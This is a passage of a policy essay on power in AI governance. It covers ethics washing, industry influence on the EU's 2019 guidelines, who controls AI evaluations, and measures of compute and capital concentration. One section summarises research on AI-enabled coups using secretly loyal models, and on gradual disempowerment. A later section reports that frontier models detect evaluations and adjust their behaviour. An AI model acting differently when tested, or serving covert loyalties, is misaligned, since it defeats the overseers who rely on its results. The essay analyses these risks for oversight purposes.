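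Wagner gives the example of a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, which the speaker blamed on the British government. Wagner also criticises the European Commission's plan to derive ethics guidelines from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and asks why the Commission did not simply call for those rights to be implemented. In Wagner's view, a right repeated in a voluntary guideline becomes merely a "potential" right, with no court to uphold it. This is a little unfair, because the Charter stayed in force and nobody lost a legal right, although companies may have gained time.

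To separate serious ethical approaches from the rest, Wagner proposes six minimum criteria:

1. Outsiders take part early and regularly.
2. An independent external body can exercise oversight.
3. The procedures show why decision makers decided as they did.
4. The list of standards is stable, with plausible reasons for including some values over others.
5. Ethics does not replace fundamental rights or human rights.
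6. The commitments explain how they relate to existing law, including what happens when the two conflict.

These criteria would exclude much ethics washing, but a framework could meet all six and still score worlds A and B the same, because none of the criteria concerns ownership. Independent oversight comes closest, but the overseer might have authority over the system and none over a sale of the company. The argument that ethics replaces law is therefore separate from the argument that frameworks assess the wrong object, and a framework could answer one without answering the other.

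Later writers have tried to separate ethics from this role. Rességuier and Rodrigues, in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!* (2020), agree that using ethics as a substitute for law invites abuse. They blame the reliance on lists of principles, which they consider especially easy for industry to manipulate. They maintain that ethics has powerful teeth that the field barely uses. Delacroix and Wagner (2021) say ethics has a bad name in this area largely because of a confusion between ethics and politics. *AI Ethics Needs Good Data* (2021) similarly calls "AI ethics" a depoliticised language, and argues for putting broader questions of power and privilege first.

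*From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) replies to the critics from within moral philosophy. Companies do use the word "ethics" to support self-regulation, but critics' condemnation of this has led to what Bietti calls "ethics bashing", in which people dismiss moral philosophy as trivial because they identify it with ethics boards and corporate codes. Moral philosophy is a way of questioning practices, including self-regulation. The critics do seem to need it, because someone who objects that a few executives hold too much power is making a moral judgement, and will need reasons for it if the executives disagree.

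The historical record is mixed on whether ethics has displaced law. Binding law eventually followed both the *Belmont Report* and the European guidelines, which Wagner had criticised before their publication. A supporter of Wagner could answer that the guidelines delayed the AI Act, and nobody can test this by comparison with a Europe that never wrote them. Britain's reliance on non-binding guidance fits the argument better, but a government that disliked regulation might have passed no law even without the guidance. Parliamentary records would be the most useful evidence, because they could show how often ministers gave voluntary commitments as their reason for postponing or weakening a bill.

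### A safe system that serves a few people

The three arguments so far apply to a benefits system as much as to a frontier model. A fourth assumes that AI becomes much more capable and that developers deliver nearly everything they promise. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even a model that has no dangerous faults and does exactly what its controller asks could help a small group seize control of a state.

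Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power needed the help of many people, such as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a leader needs far fewer of them. Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make seizing power easier: AI systems in government or the armed forces that are openly loyal to one leader, systems that somebody has secretly made loyal to another person, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable models.

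An illegal order is more likely to be stopped when more people are needed to carry it out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an order needs 1,000 people, that each has a 1% chance of refusing, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that everyone obeys is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If obedient AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to 0.99^10, or about 90%. Real people influence one another, and coups can survive some refusals, so only the direction of the change matters. The replacement is dangerous because the AI obeys, which a safety assessment would normally count in its favour. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

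A developer could reply that a well-designed model would refuse such orders. An assessor could test for this property of the system, so principles about safety may offer more protection against a coup than the critics allow. But whoever controls the training could remove the refusals, or keep a copy that never had them. An assessor would therefore also need to know who can retrain the model and whether anyone else would notice, which are facts about the model's holder. It is also uncertain whether AI could replace enough soldiers and officials before courts, rival agencies and foreign governments could react.

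Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe how people could lose influence without anybody seizing it. Governments and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step can be sensible on its own. A company automates a department because its competitors have done so, and a ministry that now raises most of its revenue from data centres is under slightly less pressure to keep wage earners content.

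Sienicki and Sienicki help to specify what this argument has to prove. They define permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, and note that people might remain alive and prosperous throughout. This requires authority to pass to AI, human agency to erode, and the means of restoring it to disappear. Delegation is only the first step, since people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Each further step needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how likely any of this is.

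Checklists are badly suited to detecting gradual disempowerment, since a hundred departments could each delegate one minor decision to AI and each receive a low impact score. Gradual disempowerment is also a problem for the critics. If their complaint is that frameworks fail to name the holders of power, the obvious remedy is to name them. But a long list of owners could suggest that power was widely shared even if every owner had handed their decisions to AI, so somebody would also have to check whether the people on the list still made the decisions.

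### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Some people concerned with safety would accept or even welcome more concentration. A regulator with forty inspectors can assign all forty to a single developer, but only two to each of twenty. A single developer has no rival to race and can spend longer on testing. Thieves would also have fewer places from which they could steal a dangerous model. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's call for a means of stabilising the world would be easier to meet if only a few organisations had to stop.

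When a crime needs the cooperation of many officials, one conscientious person can stop it by refusing. Having many developers makes a disaster more likely by the same arithmetic, because one careless company can cause it. If each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance that at least one of twenty does so is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

This calculation assumes that a developer is equally careful with or without competitors, which may be false in either direction. Competition may tempt a company to cut its testing, but a monopolist has no competitors who might expose its faults or hire away its worried staff. Sienicki and Sienicki add that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may be correlated. Twenty hospitals with one supplier, for example, could all fail at once. A government may also depend on one company too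 heavily to shut it down, however many inspectors it has.

Concentration also makes it easier to seize power. A developer with nineteen rivals of similar strength would have to expect resistance from them, including from models as capable as its own, while a developer far ahead of everyone else would not. Having more developers therefore increases the danger from the least careful but reduces the danger from the most ambitious. Which effect matters more depends on how much harm one careless developer could do and how large a lead a coup would require, and nobody has measured either.

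The conflict already affects decisions about releases. IHRB observes that concern about concentrated power intensifies when developers restrict an advanced system to selected commercial customers. A restricted release may well keep the system away from criminals, but it also widens the gap between the chosen customers and everybody else. IT for Change warns that safety regulation can also help the largest companies consolidate their position, because rules aimed at highly capable models but binding on every company burden the smaller ones most.

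Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the number of developers with the number of people who can stop them. Twenty companies might each have a chief executive whom nobody can overrule, while a single company might need the consent of three independent bodies before every release. The safety case supports having few developers, and the worry about coups supports having many people who can refuse, so one can in principle accept both. But keeping the three bodies independent of the company would be hard if the whole economy relied on it.

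### Which distribution would be just

Critics who object to the present distribution of power often do not specify a better one. Kalluri's test gives a direction for shifting power, from the most powerful to the least, and so resembles the "vector field" approach of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn. A direction is enough for many decisions, such as whether benefit claimants should be able to challenge a refusal, but not for all. For example, publishing a model that excels at breaking into computer networks would give capability to people who had little, and some of them would use it to rob hospitals.

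When the critics propose specific remedies, they disagree. Wheeler and Baer want competitive markets under rules set in the public interest. IT for Change wants an "AI commons" based on collective rights, with public money for research in developing countries. Türk calls for regulation and an equitable sharing of AI's benefits. A market of twenty private American companies might satisfy Wheeler and Baer, but it would do little to address IT for Change's concerns, which include poorer countries' dependence on American and Chinese technology. The claim that principles neglect power is itself general enough for people with different aims to endorse.

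The critics can reasonably reply that people can recognise an abuse without a complete theory of justice. A market of twenty companies, a public monopoly and a commons are all defective if nobody can sanction or overrule a developer. Principles of fairness are also incomplete, since they don't settle who should get the last hospital bed, yet few people conclude that a checklist should leave fairness out. But a ban on unchecked power rules out only the worst arrangements. It would not help a government choose between one closely supervised developer and twenty loosely supervised ones, and that choice is much more likely to come up.

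## Who writes the principles and who checks compliance

A government that prefers one closely supervised developer to twenty loosely supervised ones needs someone to define close supervision and someone to check that it happens. Developers have a stake in how both jobs are done, and they often know more than anyone else about the systems being supervised.

An assessor who wants to know who shaped a framework can look for four records:

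1. The drafters, with their employers, funders and board seats.
2. The successive drafts, with whatever disappeared between them.
3. The objections, with the names of the people who raised them.
4. The groups and countries that the framework affects but that had no part in writing it.

The two lists of names identify who had a chance to influence the text, but finding out who used that chance requires comparing the drafts and objections. Outsiders can't do this if the drafting was confidential, as it was for the Dumfries House Principles in 2026.

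### The EU expert group of 2018 and 2019

The best-documented case is the group that wrote the European guidelines of 2019. The European Commission appointed its 52 members in June 2018. Klöver and Fanta's article *No red lines*, which draws on interviews with members, counts 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Another three came from lobbying associations, so industry made up half the group. The group also included four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights.

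A list giving one employer for each member would still have missed some connections. It would have shown the software company SAP only once, for the member who worked there. But another member headed Digitaleurope, a lobbying association that SAP belonged to, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Two members had the job of proposing "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops they proposed four: research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that operate in disguise. Metzinger says industry members then pushed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented European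 consumer organisations, says the head of Digitaleurope, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

The drafts allow a partial check on whether industry had the term "red lines" removed. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published that December, covers all four subjects in a chapter on "critical concerns". The chapter does not call them red lines, and it states that the group's members had not agreed on how far, if at all, they were a concern. If industry did get the term removed from this chapter, it did so before the public consultation. The more than 500 people who commented saw only a list of concerns, so they could not object to the removal of any earlier list of prohibitions.

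The final guidelines dropped some firm wording that had survived into the consultation draft. The draft's chapter on rights said that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government", although a later chapter accepted limited scoring if the procedure was transparent. The final version left out the sentence with "never" and asked that any scoring have a clear justification and be proportionate. Metzinger complained that the finished document had no non-negotiable principles left. This is a slight overstatement, because the guidelines still describe some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. But a developer can dispute whether a product offends human dignity much more easily than whether it scores citizens.

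Members from outside industry also secured a cut. Klöver and Fanta report that a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes too intelligent to control, was shortened because the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if it stayed. (They say that only a footnote remained, but the final text also has a short paragraph.) Dignum and Floridi were only two of 52 members, but the group presumably wanted to keep their names on the document. A credible threat to leave can give a member more influence than several seats would, so a head count by sector is weak evidence of who controlled the text. A head count would also place Bergmann, who helped to draft the red lines, on the side that Metzinger blames for deleting them.

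Most of the criticism comes from people whose proposals were rejected. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom 2019) supports Metzinger's account, but Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on passages the group left out. A record of who objected to which sentence would do more to settle the dispute than further interviews.

The defenders had a stake in the result too. ALLAI's *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day* announced that the organisation's three founders, including Dignum, were proud to have contributed. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group's work at the Commission, gives a fuller defence in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Smuha explains that the group had to turn principles into steps a developer could take, which philosophers could not have done alone. The members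 came from 28 countries and 44% of them were women. The public comments were as divided as the group was, especially about long-term risks. These points answer the charge that the group was narrow, but not the charge that half of it worked for industry, since a group with members from many countries can still draw heavily on industry.

Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, but he also called them a compromise "of which I am not proud" in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. The article also calls the idea of "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. On that view, the guidelines' title directs attention to the machine and away from the company behind it.

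The loss of the red lines did not decide what the law would say. In June 2019 the same group called for a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals in its policy recommendations, which Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting. The AI Act later prohibited some kinds of social scoring and restricted live facial recognition by the police, but it does not cover military systems. The work on ethics did delay the work on law by some months, because in November 2018 the group stopped discussing legislation for fear of finishing the guidelines late. Critics of ethics washing usually have a much longer delay in mind, but this is one of the few that anyone has documented.

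Industry's 26 seats gave it a large say in the group's advice, but the Commission was free to ignore the whole group. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission's white paper of February 2020 had ignored the group.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models has prompted a similar complaint. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, mentions criticism that the drafting process gave industry better access than civil society. To find out whose wording survived, one would have to compare the code's drafts, as one can with drafts of the guidelines, because access alone does not establish it.

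### Evidence of capture

Capture occurs when parties steer the rules, research or oversight meant to constrain them. It can happen without bribery or even a meeting. According to Times Higher Education, Metzinger warned university leaders that technology companies were funding academic work on AI ethics to stall regulation. His claim about the companies' motive is an opinion, and researchers have found the funding easier to measure.

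*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) used public information to trace the funding of computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. More than half of the AI researchers whose funding it could trace had received money from large technology companies. The paper compares this with the tobacco industry's support for academics who questioned the dangers of smoking. The tobacco case shows that companies can fund academics to cast doubt on a product's harms, but not that these AI researchers changed their conclusions. Testing that would require comparing the work of researchers with and without company funding, ideally on the same question.

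For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how industry influences regulation. Agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and the capture of academic research in 10. These counts show what a small group of specialists worried about, but they don't measure how often the tactics work. Agenda-setting resembles the second face of power, which can't be detected in the bills that legislators debate.

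Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this kind of influence in six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes and found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must build it in line with American values. Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", although some experts before the subcommittee had called for one.

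Industry's share of the participants depends on how one counts. Leach's text gives ten of sixteen (63%), but the appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of these (38%) are labelled only as technology industry. Including three academics and researchers with current industry ties raises the share to 52%, and including two former employees raises it to 62%. It is doubtful that the former employees should count, since people who leave a company sometimes become its sharpest critics.

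The direction of influence is harder to establish than the numbers. Leach presents the senators as adopting the industry's beliefs, and quotes a vice-president of the chipmaker Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker as saying that the genie is out of the bottle. But Booker said it at the first hearing, and the Nvidia executive said it at the third. They may have picked up a common phrase, or the executive may have known what senators liked to hear. Interviews with the senators' staff about who briefed them beforehand would be better evidence than the transcripts.

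### Countries with no part in the drafting

The UN's advisory body on AI examined seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and a statement by G7 ministers. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it reported that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. No more than seven could have been party to all of them, because only the G7's seven member countries could join its statement. The 118 countries made up about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members, and most were in the global South.

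A count of the parties to an agreement doesn't distinguish a government that wrote the text from one that signed it on the last day. Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, has since described a "paradox of participation", in which poorer countries get a formal place in governance while others still set the priorities and allocate the resources. The role of poorer countries in testing AI systems is easier to examine, because published reports often record who did what.

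### Who can run the test

In July 2025 an international network of government AI safety institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom for this exercise, tested how AI agents behave when they carry out tasks on their own. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff are among the report's authors, but no document shows that Kenya ran any of the models itself. Others built the system used to run Kenya's tasks and scored the results.

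*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence). It divides power over an evaluation into two parts. *Design authority* is the ability to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. *Infrastructure authority* is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Access means the terms on which an evaluator gets these resources, and adequacy means whether they are good enough for the purpose. An evaluator is independent if it can choose its targets, run and repeat its tests, and publish its findings without needing a supplier's goodwill.

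The two kinds of authority combine in four ways:

| | Evaluator has infrastructure authority | Others have infrastructure authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator designs the test** | Constrained independence, with money as the main limit (Sunbird AI, Uganda) | Dependent innovation (AfroBench, a test of models in 64 African languages) |
| **Others design the test** | Execution without design (EU AI Office in joint testing) | Extractive collaboration (Kenya's institute in joint testing) |

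Adan and colleagues applied the framework to twelve African evaluation projects and to the roles of all ten institutes in the network's three published joint exercises. Three researchers coded each case separately and then resolved their disagreements. None of the African projects that had design authority without infrastructure authority achieved more than partial independence. The only two projects rated "high" had both kinds of authority.

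Part of this result follows from the definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, because an evaluator that cannot run a test cannot count as fully independent. Some of the coding is also debatable. They treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, since the donor can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but count a technology company's free computing credits as only partial control. A foundation can also decline to renew a grant, but the distinction is reasonable when the company giving the credits makes the model under test. Uhura, a set of science and truthfulness questions in African languages, tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this changed the results, but a later round of tests might depend on OpenAI's willingness to provide credits again.

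More computers would not always give countries a larger role. A study of foetal ultrasound in five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet the African hospitals supplied the scans and had no part in the design or analysis. Wealth does not fully explain who runs the models either, since there is no record of Canada or Kenya running one in any of the joint exercises. We cannot tell from the documents whether either country wanted to. This arrangement may have reduced accuracy. Automatic scoring in the 2025 exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the scoring.

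The same two questions apply to richer evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the world's best-equipped evaluators, designs its own tests and runs models in joint exercises. But Rost notes that it depends on developers' cooperation for models they have not yet released. It cannot compel them to provide a model, nor can it block a release. For unreleased models, it therefore has plenty of design authority but lacks part of the infrastructure authority.

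### When the overseer understands less than the overseen

An evaluator with the necessary computers, money and full access to a model may still be unable to tell what the model will do. Rost examines this problem in six arrangements, ranging from American courts' use of software that predicts reoffending to frontier developers' voluntary commitments, and asks why the overseers cannot find out what they need to know.

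| Obstacle | Rost's example | Does disclosure help? |
|---|---|---|
| A company keeps the method secret | Software for criminal sentencing | Yes |
| There is too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices in the US | Partly |
| Technical bodies turn legal values into standards | EU AI Act | Partly |
| Nobody can verify the thing directly | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI | No |
| The system behaves differently under test | UK AI Security Institute | No |
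| The developer sets, runs and interprets its own tests | Voluntary commitments | No |

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, whereas a test can show that an AI model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Rost cites evidence that frontier models detect evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their behaviour. Transparency rules were written to deal with companies that hide information, and they do much less about a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

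Rost also rated each arrangement on six requirements, including accountability and non-domination. The US regulator of medical devices received one "strained" or "failing" mark, sentencing software and the AI Act three each, the UK institute four and voluntary commitments six. Rost warns against reading these counts as a steady decline as AI becomes more capable, because one person gave all the ratings and the most capable systems also have the weakest institutions. The medical regulator did better than the courts although it oversees more sophisticated technology, which suggests that legal powers and experience matter a good deal.

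The last obstacle in the table probably has little to do with capability. A company that wrote its own rules for a simple spreadsheet, checked its own compliance and decided what the result meant would face the same obstacle as a frontier developer. An outside checker would remove it in both cases, but would not stop a frontier model from recognising a test. A framework therefore needs both independence and technical skill, and can fail if it lacks either.

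### Consulting a party and letting it decide

Developers reply that they have to take part because nobody else has the necessary knowledge. This is a strong argument. Smuha's point about practical guidance applies even more to frontier models, because their developers have seen failures they have not published. A rule written without them might require a test that does not work, or miss a danger that the company's engineers know about.

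But the argument only supports consulting developers, and giving them a vote or a veto would need further justification. US regulation of medical devices shows that a regulator can use companies' knowledge without letting them make the decision. Manufacturers supply the evidence about their devices, advisory committees discuss it in public, and the regulator decides and can order a recall. The system's weak point comes after approval, when the regulator still depends heavily on manufacturers to report problems with their own devices.

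If a regulator understands too little to question the evidence, its right to decide may become a formality. Rost's analysis suggests that stopping a system takes less understanding than judging it, which partly answers this problem. A regulator can refuse permission until a developer produces an explanation that independent experts can follow. This would keep some safe and useful systems off the market, and their developers could fairly complain, but it would at least leave the job of explaining a system to the developer, who knows more about it.

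Dahl's measure of power offers a way to tell consultation from control after the event. For a party to the drafting, an assessor can calculate:

M = P(group drops a clause, if the party objects) − P(group drops a clause, if the party does not object)

Suppose a group considers 40 clauses and drops 20. Industry members object to 20 clauses, and the group drops 16 of these and 4 of the other 20, so their score is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Consumer representatives also object to 20, but the group drops 11 of these and 9 of the rest, so their score is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. If both attended every meeting, the group could still truthfully report that it had consulted them equally.

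The measure has limits. Industry may have objected to clauses that everybody disliked, which would inflate its score. The measure also misses clauses that nobody proposed because they expected industry to block them. Calculating it requires a record of objections, which the EU group did not publish. A party with a high score may also have had the better arguments, so a high score is a reason to read those arguments and ask who was in a position to reject them.

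Some texts need the developer's consent. Only the companies could have made the Seoul commitments, and a company would have little reason to keep a promise it had no say in. Relying on their consent becomes a problem when a government adopts the companies' promises as its own standard, because the public is then subject to a rule that only the companies agreed to.

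## How to record who holds capability, capital and decision-making power

A government that relies on a developer's promises needs to know what the developer controls and who could overrule it. Much of this information is public but scattered across share prospectuses, court files, satellite images and researchers' estimates. A record of holdings brings it together in three parts, for capability, capital and decision-making power. Every entry needs a date and a source, and estimated figures also need a range.

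### Capability: who owns the chips and who uses them

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest part of capability to measure, because chips are physical goods and their makers report sales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, expresses compute in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many basic operations per second. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. The conversion is rough, since a chip's real performance depends on the task.

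Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds the most, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and around three-quarters of its compute comes from chips it designed.

The companies that use the chips are often different. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for five leading developers in December 2025:

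| Developer | Compute used, median (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI ranks first by median, but the intervals overlap so much that Google DeepMind may well have had more. Recording only the ranking would therefore overstate what is known. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research, cloud customers and products such as advertising.

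A record of compute should name both its owner and its user. OpenAI would barely appear in a list of owners, although it probably used more compute than any other developer. A list of users would leave out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, although OpenAI and Anthropic could not operate without such suppliers. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a large data centre in Tennessee, and Anthropic, one of its competitors, as the user. The record for such a site should also state who can cut the user off and how much notice they have to give.

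A record of who uses compute needs to define "use". Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and the developer may be unable to move the compute that runs those models to its own research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* follows each company's accounts. It counts this compute as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it, but does not count it as OpenAI's before 2026, when OpenAI did not pay for it. The choice of how to count it may change a developer's total by 10–25%, which is enough to affect the ranking.

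These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. The figures also cover only part of the world's supply, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers. Their share may grow substantially within a few years. Hospital groups and frontier developers may both own AI chips, but only the developers are likely to train a frontier model with them.

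### Released and unreleased models

Two companies with equal compute can have very different models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. The average gap was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

That comparison covers only models that outsiders can test. If a developer has a better unreleased model, the true gap is larger by an amount that only the developer knows. Access to Anthropic's Mythos model, for example, widened in stages, and at each stage a different group could do things that nobody else could. The company briefed senior US officials about the model before anyone outside could use it. In April 2026 it announced a programme to deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and it later gave access to government partners.

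An assessor could record who holds capability by noting three dates for each model: when the developer first used it internally, when the first outsiders got access, and when the public did. If these were 1 January, 1 April and 1 July, the developer would have had the model to itself for three months, and its chosen partners would then have had access for three months before the public. The record should name those partners. Developers have a legitimate reason to hide the first date from competitors, but they could give it to a regulator in confidence.

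### Capability in different countries

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many chips went to companies based in China, but not where the world's chips are located. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

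Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's compute mainly from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They left out one zone of the campus because its buildings had too little cooling for AI chips. Of the four remaining buildings, three were already operating. They inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's estimated chip sales, and assumed that chips were installed four months after sale. They arrived at about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the compute at Colossus 2.

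The 90% interval for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents. Even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, Horinger's share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. Horinger is far behind even at the top of that range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

A comparison of two sites is weaker evidence about their countries than about the sites themselves. Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese sites that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented compute at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, roughly twelve times Horinger's capacity, and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China also exclude smuggled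 chips.

Rented compute is less secure than owned compute, because a foreign cloud company or its government may be able to withdraw it. China's domestic supply is growing from a low base. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. A fair entry for any country would give separate figures for the chips its companies own, rent at home and rent abroad.

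### Capital: spending, valuations and cross-ownership

Planned spending gives an early indication of who will own the next generation of chips. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to about $740 billion. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI projected $770 billion for the largest cloud companies, and over $1 trillion for 2027. The $740 billion and $770 billion totals may cover different companies, and capital spending includes non-AI items such as Amazon's warehouses.

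Developers that rent their compute spend less on buildings and chips, so their long-term commitments are more informative. Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (its first sale of shares to the public) in October 2026. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing listed $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The totals may differ because companies can commit to purchases without signing leases, so anyone keeping a record has to specify which commitments it includes. On either figure, Anthropic had promised its suppliers at least three times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand.

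A company's valuation is harder to interpret because it is what investors think the whole company is worth, not money the company can spend. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in June 2026. On 20 November Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91, 7% above the offer price of $83. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that those trades were between investors and did not change what the company had raised. The share offering and a private sale alongside it brought Anthropic about $117 billion after costs, which is the better measure of what it can buy.

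Some of the money came from Anthropic's suppliers. Broadcom, which supplies it with computing equipment and offers financing to help it pay the rent, bought about $1 billion of its shares. Google, which provides much of Anthropic's compute, bought about $10 billion. Before the sale, Anthropic could have asked Google for another $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and afterwards it could ask for $10 billion. Google's total contribution could therefore stay the same, but half of it had become a definite payment for shares.

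Google is one of many investors in Anthropic, and it also supplies Anthropic with compute and competes with it. Separate lists of shareholders, suppliers and developers would each show only one of these roles. An assessor needs all three in one entry to see that Google may gain when Anthropic does well, when Anthropic spends more on compute, and when Anthropic loses customers to Google's models. These interests conflict, and an assessor cannot predict from the record which will prevail. But a regulator could use it to decide where to look if Google suddenly changed its terms.

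### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the standard measure of how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. For the planned spending that Fortune reported, the calculation is:

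| Company | Planned spending in 2026 ($ billion) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | 29.7 | 884 |
| Alphabet | 205 | 27.7 | 767 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 23.0 | 528 |
| Meta | 145 | 19.6 | 384 |
| Total | 740 | 100 | 2,563 |

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The four companies score 2,563, mostly because no others were counted. Four firms with equal shares would score 4 × 25² = 2,500, so the differences between these companies add only 63 points.

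A different set of companies would be just as easy to defend. An assessor interested in who rents out compute might leave out Meta, which has no cloud division, according to Epoch AI. The index for the other three is about 3,370. An assessor interested in all buyers of AI chips would add more companies. Adding six that each spent $50 billion (an invented figure) would lower the index to 1,436, and the market would no longer count as highly concentrated. Errors in the spending figures barely change the index. If Alphabet and Meta each spent 10% less than their upper limits, the index for the original four would be 2,583.

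An assessor should therefore define the market before calculating the index, and explain the choice. Competition authorities define a market by asking which products a customer could switch to. An assessor can't tell this from the four companies' spending plans, because Amazon and Meta can both buy chips without offering customers the same service.

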